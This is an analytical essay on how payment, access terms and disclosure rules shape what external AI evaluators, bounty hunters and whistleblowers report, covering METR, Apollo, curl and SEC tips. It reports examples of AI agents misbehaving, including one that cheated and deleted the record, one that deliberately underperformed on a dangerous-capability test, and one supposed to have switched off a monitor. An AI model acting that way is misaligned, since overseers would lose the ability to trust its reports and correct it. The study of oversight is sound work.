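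The direction of the bias found in Gujarat seems much more likely to carry over to AI evaluation than its size. A backchecker in Gujarat could return to the same chimney ten days later, but an AI incident may leave traces only in records that the company holds. A miss is therefore less likely to come to light, so the temptation to stay silent should be greater. On the other hand, Gujarat's auditors were dozens of firms competing on price to supply a report that the regulator hardly read. AI evaluators are few, journalists know them by name, and several are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. The share of violations that Gujarat's auditors missed, two-thirds, is therefore not a reliable estimate for AI evaluators.

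### Access as payment

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by accepting access and tokens from the companies it evaluates, but no fee. An unpaid evaluator can still have a conflict, however, because it may need the company to invite it back.

In the formula for the assessor's decision, the contract's value can be something other than money, such as access to a company's next model. If an unwelcome report makes the company less likely to grant that access, the evaluator loses something of value by reporting, just as a contractor would. Access may have a stronger effect than a fee, because an evaluator can replace a lost fee with money from another client or a donor, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that loses access may also lose donors who fund work that depends on it.

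METR's list of its risk assessments gives some idea of this dependence. METR marks 19 of the 22 entries as partnerships with a company and three as having no company involvement. Those three all concern models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). METR could have done some of the other 19 using only the public version of a model, but it could not have reviewed a company's internal monitoring that way.

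The terms under negotiation in October 2026 could deepen evaluators' dependence on the companies they observe. According to Reuters, one proposed measure would prevent an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave the evaluator with no other laboratory to work at if its host ended the arrangement. Anthropic also told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, while it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. An established evaluator therefore has a freedom that new ones lack and that it could lose.

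Evaluators with access to a company can still publish critical reports about it. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in while working in partnership with OpenAI. But the break-in was already public, so OpenAI would have gained little from silence. An ambiguous incident known only to the company and its evaluator would be a much harder test, and outsiders would rarely learn how the evaluator handled it.

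### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The researchers' letter of 18 September on embedded evaluation came from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose chair, according to NPR, is head of governance at Transluce. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators they embed and have no other significant commercial business with them. It also asks evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and refuse "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator’s findings". Because the Forum is an industry group, some of the people who proposed these conditions would have to meet them.

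This last condition rules out a bonus for a clean report but not a flat fee from the company under assessment. In Gujarat, a plant could pay a fixed price for each audit and still reward leniency by hiring the same auditor again, and the letter leaves the choice of whom to hire with the company. The condition would also be hard to apply to access, because a company that withholds its next model from a critical evaluator doesn't have to explain why and may well have reasons unrelated to the criticism.

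The letter also asks each company to embed several organisations with expertise in different areas of risk, and to let them share where their conclusions differ. This could help if two organisations examine the same records, because either could report what the other left out, but there is no such check if each covers a separate area.

The Forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to passages quoted by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

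### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. He describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help set up evaluation organisations, and says that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how readers would react if oil companies had the same relationship with the groups that assessed them. People involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which became the subject of a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

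His most convincing point there is that the checklist question covers only people who work for a developer during the evaluation, so it misses anyone who has just left or is about to join. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent years, and he cites PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also gives examples from METR. One person who worked on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, and the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Another person contributed to a report that covered OpenAI after recently leaving the company, and that report's checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

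A job offer is a potential payment that grows with the company's goodwill, so it fits the formula as well as a contract does. However, Bak-Coleman's link for the first example leads to METR's own disclosures. He also quotes METR's test for conflicts, which is broader than the checklist question. It requires staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who saw the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. So METR's practice seems to have caught at least one conflict that the checklist question missed. This only partly answers the criticism, because disclosure warns readers that the evaluator may be biased but doesn't help them estimate by how much.

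Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the assessor but, on Bak-Coleman's reading, only requires disclosure if a competitor owns a stake in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor with influence over an assessor would probably push it to report more faults, so readers would have to worry about false alarms rather than unreported faults.

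The criticism about donors is harder to assess. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor whose fortune depends on an AI company has a financial reason to prefer clean reports. But people who fund the search for dangers in AI presumably want them found. It isn't obvious which motive would be stronger, or whether the evaluator's staff would notice either. Disclosure seems the least readers should expect, though this bias is more speculative than the bias from a client who can refuse the next contract.

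### The case for company payment

The main argument for letting companies pay is that few others will fund the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Even that plan would take money from the companies, through a common fund. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". A company-paid evaluator may be better for readers than none, if that is the realistic alternative, as long as they know that a problem going unreported is only weak evidence that it didn't occur.

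Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than people. Companies have some room to avoid hard questions. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out practices for using outside assessors "where appropriate", and no outside authority decides when their use is appropriate.

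The other argument is reputation. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* claims that experts who have built a public name over decades are harder to capture or pressure than anonymous raters. Forum AI sells evaluations, so it has an interest in readers believing this, but the claim has some independent support. Duflo and colleagues mention evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's unreformed market. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with only a few auditors, as in AI evaluation. But they point out that the United States has had trouble with report quality even in very concentrated markets.

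Concern for its reputation restrains an evaluator only to the extent that others are likely to discover incidents it missed. This safeguard is therefore probably weakest for the internal incidents that embedded assessors are there to look for.

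## What happens when observers are paid for each finding?

Bounty hunters earn nothing by staying silent, so if a report takes little effort to send and might win a prize, they have a reason to send weak cases along with strong ones and let the reader sort them. A contracted assessor has a reason to leave out doubtful faults, because reporting one may lose them a client.

### How cheap reports lose their meaning

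Suppose a company pays $500 for each fault it confirms. A hunter who cares only about money will send a report if

probability of a fault × prize > cost of sending the report

Observers A, B and C in the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 deployments are faulty, can be treated as one hunter with three different cut-offs. The table shows what the hunter sends as the cost of a report falls. The last column applies to a reader who has time to check only 200 reports and picks them at random if there are more.

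| Cost of sending a report | Lowest probability worth reporting | Reports sent | Real faults among them | Precision | Real faults found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 50% | 29 | 20 | 69% | 20 |
| $100 | 20% | 170 | 80 | 47% | 80 |
| $10 | 2% | 635 | 95 | 15% | 30 |
| $1 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 20 |

At $10 a report, the hunter behaves like the eager observer B. Compared with the row above, the reader gets 465 more reports and 15 more real faults, or one for every 31 extra reports. At $1 the hunter reports every deployment, so a report reveals nothing. A reader with unlimited time would still find more faults further down the table, but a reader with limited time finds most in the second row. (This assumes the hunter hasn't noticed that many reports go unread. One who had noticed might send fewer.)

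Fines for failing to report can have the same effect. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, by the economist Előd Takáts, shows this with a model of the reports that banks must send to the government about suspicious transactions. The bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is. The government can fine the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting one needlessly. As the fine rises, the bank plays safe by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious, and each report carries less information. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if it had received no reports.

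If filing a report costs the bank $100, expected fines of $200, $500, $5,000 and $50,000 for staying silent about a real case produce the same four cut-offs as in the table. In Takáts's model, fines that are too small are also a problem, because they give the bank little reason to monitor transactions. He therefore recommends moderate fines with a fee for each report.

### Bounties for misbehaving AI agents

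Between 5 August and 9 September 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) reports that the contest drew 295 submissions, of which nine won. The top entry won $1,000, three won $500 each and five won $250 each.

Palisade had eight criteria. Four were about the misbehaviour itself, which had to be plausible, within the abilities of current or imminent AI systems, genuinely harmful, and spontaneous, meaning that no contrived prompt had produced it. The other four were about its effect on an audience: "viral potential", novelty, a threat non-experts would grasp, and a scenario someone could explain in two or three sentences.

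Each contributor sent a prompt, a description and a sealed computing environment for the agent to work in. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment and had a language model search the logs for genuine misalignment. People then examined all the examples and gave prizes to the most compelling.

About 3% of entries won, but more than that may have shown real misbehaviour. An entry could show it and still lose because it was hard to explain, or because it resembled cheating at chess, which the criteria gave as an example of a case too well known to enter. Turtayev and colleagues published the submissions but gave no reasons for rejecting the other 286, so somebody would have to label each one to estimate how many showed real misbehaviour.

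In the top winning entry, the agent was supposed to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it, then deleted the file that recorded its cheating. In another, the agent deliberately answered two questions wrong on a test of dangerous abilities, because a higher score would have stopped its release. However, some of the winning entries' prompts came close to inviting misconduct. Two used a number-guessing game whose instructions said that judges would read only the agent's own account of its method and generally wouldn't review the logs. Palisade highlighted such nudges in its write-up.

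Contributors could refine an entry until it met the criteria, and Palisade didn't test whether the behaviour survived small changes to the prompt. Turtayev and colleagues distinguish this kind of search from finding unprompted misbehaviour in real use. A winning entry therefore documents a flaw rather than an incident. It is good evidence that an agent can behave in a certain way, but almost no evidence of how often agents do so in ordinary use. Still, Palisade paid $3,750 in prizes for nine worked examples that others can rerun, and it is doubtful that all nine would have appeared in such a usable form without the contest.

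AI developers have published much less about their own safety bounties. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded only six findings since July 2025. The average payout over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may already be robust, that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. It rates the first explanation the most likely. Outsiders can't check which is right because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it has rejected or why.

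According to the same post, OpenAI generally requires a hunter to be able to reproduce a problem at least half the time, although it accepts less reproducible ones if the harm would be great. This rule keeps out flukes, but it could also exclude many real problems. If an agent leaks private data in 5% of the sessions in which it reads a certain kind of email, 100,000 such sessions would produce about 5,000 leaks, and a hunter might earn nothing for finding the cause. A bounty with such a strict rule works more like the reluctant observer C than like B.

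Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for ways to get past its safeguards on biological questions. Participants must be invited or apply successfully, and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Google pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI system taking harmful rogue actions. The post gives no count of submissions or confirmed findings for either company.

Open contests attract far more entries. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2022 OpenAI contest for feedback on ChatGPT, which received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought that OpenAI's researchers had learned nothing valuable from the entries, although they gained more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of a single problem. A participant, ndurner, reports in *Safety evaluation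 competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that a 2025 contest to find flaws in OpenAI's gpt-oss model drew more than 600 submissions. Bounties for finding bias in AI systems are rarer. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five programmes, and lists false reports and the labour of validating claims among their difficulties.

Rethink Priorities argues that even if single submissions are seldom valuable, a developer can learn from a large number of them which kinds of attack are easiest. This is plausible, but the counts also depend on which findings hunters think will win prizes. A developer that pays well for one type of flaw will receive many reports of it, regardless of how often it occurs in use.

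### curl's bounty and the flood of reports

The best-documented flood of reports comes from ordinary software security. curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations. Its bug bounty ran for more than six years and paid roughly $500 for a minor vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024, the project had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, at a total cost of $84,260, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project.

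Language models then made it easy to write something that looked like a vulnerability report. A sample report in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen, and included made-up output from a debugging tool. Someone still had to check such reports. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the security team consisted of seven experienced maintainers, and that assessing a report could take from hours to several days.

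In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some identified ordinary bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg decided to end the bounty, which he said was mainly to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Under its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl never offers rewards.

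| Period | Bounty? | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the bounty to October 2024 | Yes | 477, about 6 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | One every 50 hours | "A small fraction" |
| Sixteen hours in January 2026 | Yes | 7 | None |
| Later in 2026 | No | One a day | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | No | About 10 a day | Not published |
| One batch from Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | No | 45 | 11% |

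The fabricated reports disappeared within months of the payments ending, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg says the main reason is that AI tools for finding bugs have improved. He adds that countless other projects have seen the same change. The earlier history also suggests that money wasn't the sole cause of the flood. curl offered prizes for years without one, and it came only when reports became far easier to produce. Both facts fit the formula above, in which the effort of sending a report matters as much as the prize. The prizes probably made the flood worse, but no comparison isolates their effect.

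Stenberg had hoped that people would go on reporting real vulnerabilities for free, and they did. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* gives figures of one report a day with 15–16% confirmed, which implies nearly five confirmed vulnerabilities a month. The average under the bounty, up to October 2024, was about one a month. Payment evidently wasn't necessary once good tools were widely available, though public credit for a discovery may have served as a reward instead.

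The good reports caused a new problem because they took so much time to handle. In late October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, and Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. From 26 October, the project made low- and medium-severity reports public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that maintainers could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions from recent years as below high severity. It also dismisses the risk of a researcher posting a serious flaw publicly by mistake, on the grounds that researchers practically never understate a problem.

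Producing a report can now cost far less than reviewing it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software. An AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time, or about $36 per finding.

Anthropic's free scanning service shows that an observer can report too eagerly even when it isn't paid for each finding. In its first message to curl, in November, the service reported 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and classed three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about. curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor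 vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't fully comparable with earlier rates.

The scanner's precision also depends on what counts as a correct report. Its precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for real problems of any kind. AI bounty reports are similarly hard to interpret if a programme counts flaws and incidents together.

curl's experience probably carries over best to flaws in publicly available AI models, which anyone can probe with cheap tools. It tells us less about incidents inside a company, which outsiders rarely see. Checking reports about AI may also be harder. A maintainer can usually settle a dispute about curl by reading the code and running a test, while an AI agent may behave differently each time.

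### Paying clinicians to report drug reactions

Doctors and nurses, who come across harm in the course of other work, fail to report many suspected drug reactions, partly because reporting takes time. Bäckström and Mjörndal (2006) tested a small reward in northern Sweden by giving clinicians in one area lottery tickets for each report they sent. Reports from that area rose by more than half compared with a year earlier, with no such rise in a comparison area.

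Pedrós and colleagues (2009) found a much larger increase at a Spanish hospital that tied doctors' bonuses partly to reporting. The number of reports grew about fivefold, and reports of serious reactions also rose. But the hospital also ran educational meetings, and the study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so the bonuses may explain only part of the increase.

In both cases, payment seems to have prompted reports that clinicians would not otherwise have made. The sums were small, and clinicians had professional reasons not to send nonsense under their own names. More importantly, a doctor reports reactions in patients who are already taking a drug, whereas a bounty hunter can keep prompting a model until it misbehaves. Small rewards for people who run AI agents at work and see what they do would resemble the medical schemes more closely than Palisade's contest does, and so might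 produce more reports of actual incidents. The resemblance is weaker if a reporter can easily have a language model write up dozens of doubtful cases.

### Rewards for insiders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers much larger sums. In its 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, according to figures cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). That is about one award for every 530 tips. According to the Commission's annual report, two people submitted more than 14,000 of the tips. Without those tips, the rate is closer to one in 230.

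Neither ratio measures precision, because an accurate tip can still lead to no penalty, or to one below the million-dollar threshold for awards. Investigations also take years, so most of the 47 had probably sent their tips in earlier years. But the ratios show how much sorting the programme requires. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees do this work, which would mean 500 to 830 tips each in a year like 2024.

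A large reward affects people differently depending on what a report costs them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tip about real wrongdoing has a 40% chance of producing a $10 million fine, of which the informant gets $2 million. An insider who expects to lose $600,000 in future earnings by coming forward will do so for the money only if at least 75% sure. An outsider who spends $50 worth of time filling in a form will find it worthwhile even if the tip has only a 1 in 16,000 chance of being right. The same reward can therefore attract careful tips from insiders along with careless ones from outsiders, and a programme that counts all tips together will make the insiders look less reliable than they are.

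Beri and Baker play down the worry about false tips, arguing that a company's incentive to obey the law depends on how often false tips succeed, not on how many people send them. If regulators fined innocent companies often enough, obeying the law would bring little benefit. This is a fair point about deterrence, but it assumes that somebody has sorted the tips properly. Beri and Baker call for a well-staffed office, because informants will stop coming forward if true tips go unanswered.

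The evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that they make the average report better or worse. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's review of experiments in which financial rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The same review found conflicting evidence on whether money weakens moral motives. The Commission's programme led to cases with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, but nobody knows how many of those informants would have come forward without payment.

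Beri and Baker's own study, written to help design an AI whistleblower programme, looks at why people report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy, but the study did not sample AI employees. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to judge why the person spoke out.

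Money appeared to be a motive in eight of the 30 cases, and moral concern in at least 26. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, might have been moved by money alone. But only four of the 30 used an official channel that could have paid them, so most had no reward to respond to, and the cases don't show that rewards hardly matter. Whistleblowers also have a reason to stress their principles when they talk to journalists, although Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case.

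A more basic limit is that the sample contains only people who spoke up and whose cases became famous. To learn whether money brings out reports, we would also need to know whether employees who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet would have reported it for a reward. Beri and Baker gathered some information about silent colleagues but found it too sparse to publish. The sample is also small, so even if the 30 cases were a random sample of all whistleblowers, eight out of 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 14% to 44%.

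The study is more useful on what happens to whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. These are ranges because some cases had missing information. Famous cases may have provoked harsher treatment than most, but the harm would be considerable even at half these rates. The risks could be high in AI as well because, as Beri and Baker note, the field's jobs are lucrative and its social circle is small.

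Because of these costs, the main danger with insiders is that they stay silent about incidents they have good reason to suspect. A reward that covers part of their loss would lower their cut-off from a very high level, as in the move from the first row of the table to the second, where most of the additional faults are worth the extra reading. A hunter who uses a language model and loses nothing by reporting already has a low cut-off, and the same reward would push it towards zero.

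## How much of what observers learn reaches the public?

Observers can find an incident and want to report it, but still be unable to tell the public. Their agreement with the company determines which systems they may examine, whom they may talk to and what they may publish, and each of these restrictions can keep information from the public. How much readers can conclude from a report that found no problem therefore depends on the agreement.

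### How restrictions weaken a clean report

In the earlier example, a clean report from observer A, who detects 80% of faults, lowered the probability of a fault from 10% to 2.4%. Now suppose that the company adds three restrictions, one after another (the figures are invented):

- A may examine only half of the places where a fault could be. A then detects 40% of faults, and a clean report lowers the probability only to 6.9%.
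- A could recognise a quarter of those faults only by talking to staff, and the company doesn't allow it. Detection falls to 30%, and the probability after a clean report is 8.0%.
- The company strikes out half of the faults that A reports, true or false, and readers can't see that anything is missing. The public hears about 15% of faults, and the probability after a clean report is 9.0%.

A is as skilled and honest as before, but readers now learn almost nothing from a clean report. A reader who doesn't know about the restrictions will still believe the figure of 2.4%, when the true figure is nearly four times as high.

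If narrow scope or poor access keeps an observer from finding a fault, the observer may not know what the report is missing. With redaction, the observer and the company both know about the fault, and the observer could at least warn readers that the report is incomplete if the agreement allows it.

### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels:

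- **AL1 (black-box):** the evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, but learns little else about it.
- **AL2 (grey-box):** the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and receives substantial background information.
- **AL3 (white-box):** the evaluator can inspect all the model's internal workings and retrain it, and receives comprehensive information.

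More access helps evaluators avoid both missed dangers and false alarms. They also need time to repeat tests and fix broken ones, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1, the lowest of the three levels, corresponds to "best practice" in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a company could call even that level "best practice". The auditing organisation AVERI has another scale, with four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

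Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for testing what a model can do, but someone looking for incidents needs records more than access to the model's internal workings.

The evaluator also needs to see the right stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier. Apollo was seeking a role as an embedded assessor when it made this argument, but the point about timing holds, because a test that finds no problems in the finished model provides little evidence about what earlier versions did inside the company.

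Even a test just before release may not cover the version that people will use. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed this. But the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so readers had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

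### The agreements of 2026

Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors in November. Transluce published its terms in some detail, and Apollo Research outlined its own. The table compares these agreements with a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI in the summer.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
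|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information than in the first tier | Findings without approval. Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute this publicly |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier, six people) | Risks, incidents and company practices, with employee-like access. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits | Findings without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
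| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (one person each, three weeks) | The system for monitoring AI agents, including internal code and documents, with access to some staff | A broad summary. OpenAI can redact, and the evaluators can't disclose this independently |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, using agreed models and periods and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
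| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, with a handful of models and many transcripts | Findings about released models only. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

METR's terms at Anthropic look clearly better for readers than any listed for OpenAI. But METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's third tier, and the phrase "evaluators work inside Anthropic" could equally describe an organisation that needs permission to publish.

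OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. As the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. If METR finds nothing, readers will have evidence only about that run, not about OpenAI's agents in general. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than an independent assessment.

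Under Transluce's terms, its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about any such model. If the worst behaviour they find is in that model, the public report will omit it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version, so people with some power over the company would still learn of it, but the public would have to trust the committee to act.

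The parties can also dispute an assessment's scope after they sign. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

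Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions publicly, so readers learned about the dispute within three weeks of the announcement, well before any report was due. Without that right, they might have judged Apollo's eventual findings by the scope announced in November.

### What employees can tell an assessor

Employees often know which records assessors should ask for. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only with staff the company has approved. If any other employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Such an employee therefore can't simply go to Apollo to report something in confidence. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

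Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that an agent switched off a monitor last spring. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo needs separate proof, such as a log, and may not have access to the right one. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

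The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can misremember or pass on rumours, and an assessor who published every remark would raise false alarms. But it gives OpenAI a say over whether testimony against it becomes evidence. A refusal is also hard to interpret. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was wrong, the answer would reveal a trade secret, or the incident was embarrassing.

Anthropic has been more open with METR. It encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This should make METR more likely to hear about incidents it didn't know to look for, although employees may still hesitate to criticise their employer.

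Confidentiality limits discussion within evaluation organisations too. METR has six levels of confidentiality and trains new staff with mock questioning (METR, 2026). For non-public models, only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote. These rules help METR persuade companies to share secrets, but they also prevent colleagues on other projects from checking the evidence for mistakes.

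### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that it gave him no details and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

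OpenAI says the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to outside evaluation. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

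We can't choose between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But the dismissals could make assessments less informative even if OpenAI was right. Employees who can't tell which conversations got their colleagues fired may stop telling assessors things they are free to share. The three researchers, who have a stake in the dispute, say their former colleagues are already more afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules about what staff may tell an assessor.

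### Approval, redaction and delay

A company that can block whole reports affects readers differently from one that can edit them. Suppose the company publishes all of A's clean reports but blocks half of the others. A published clean report is then as informative as it would be without any blocking. But a reader who knows that A finished an assessment and that the company blocked the report should raise the probability to 47%, the same as if A had publicly reported a fault.

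In practice, a missing report may just be late. If one report in five is late for innocent reasons, a missing report raises the probability only to 19%. Fixed publication dates would make a missing report easier to interpret. Readers can draw conclusions from one only if they know about the assessment, which is one reason to announce assessments when they begin.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. According to the report, participants could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, readers wouldn't have known. Each company in the report had also seen its private findings and decided to stay, so the four may look better than the industry as a whole.

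The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and noted them only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

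METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way, though it stands by its conclusions. This admission is unusually direct evidence in the AI field that an unpaid evaluator's need for access can influence what it publishes. It doesn't show how large the effect was, and a less open evaluator might have made many more concessions.

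### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They couldn't disclose redactions independently, although they could in some earlier evaluations.

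Much of the longer report may have been technical detail of no use to the public. The summary usefully told readers that outsiders had found real gaps in the monitoring, but readers can't judge how many serious findings it omitted. A right to disclose redactions would have made the short summary easier to interpret.

The delay also means the findings may be out of date. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI expanded it while they were working. By October, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. Their findings were therefore good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring could have missed incidents before late July, but much weaker evidence about whether it could have missed them in the autumn.

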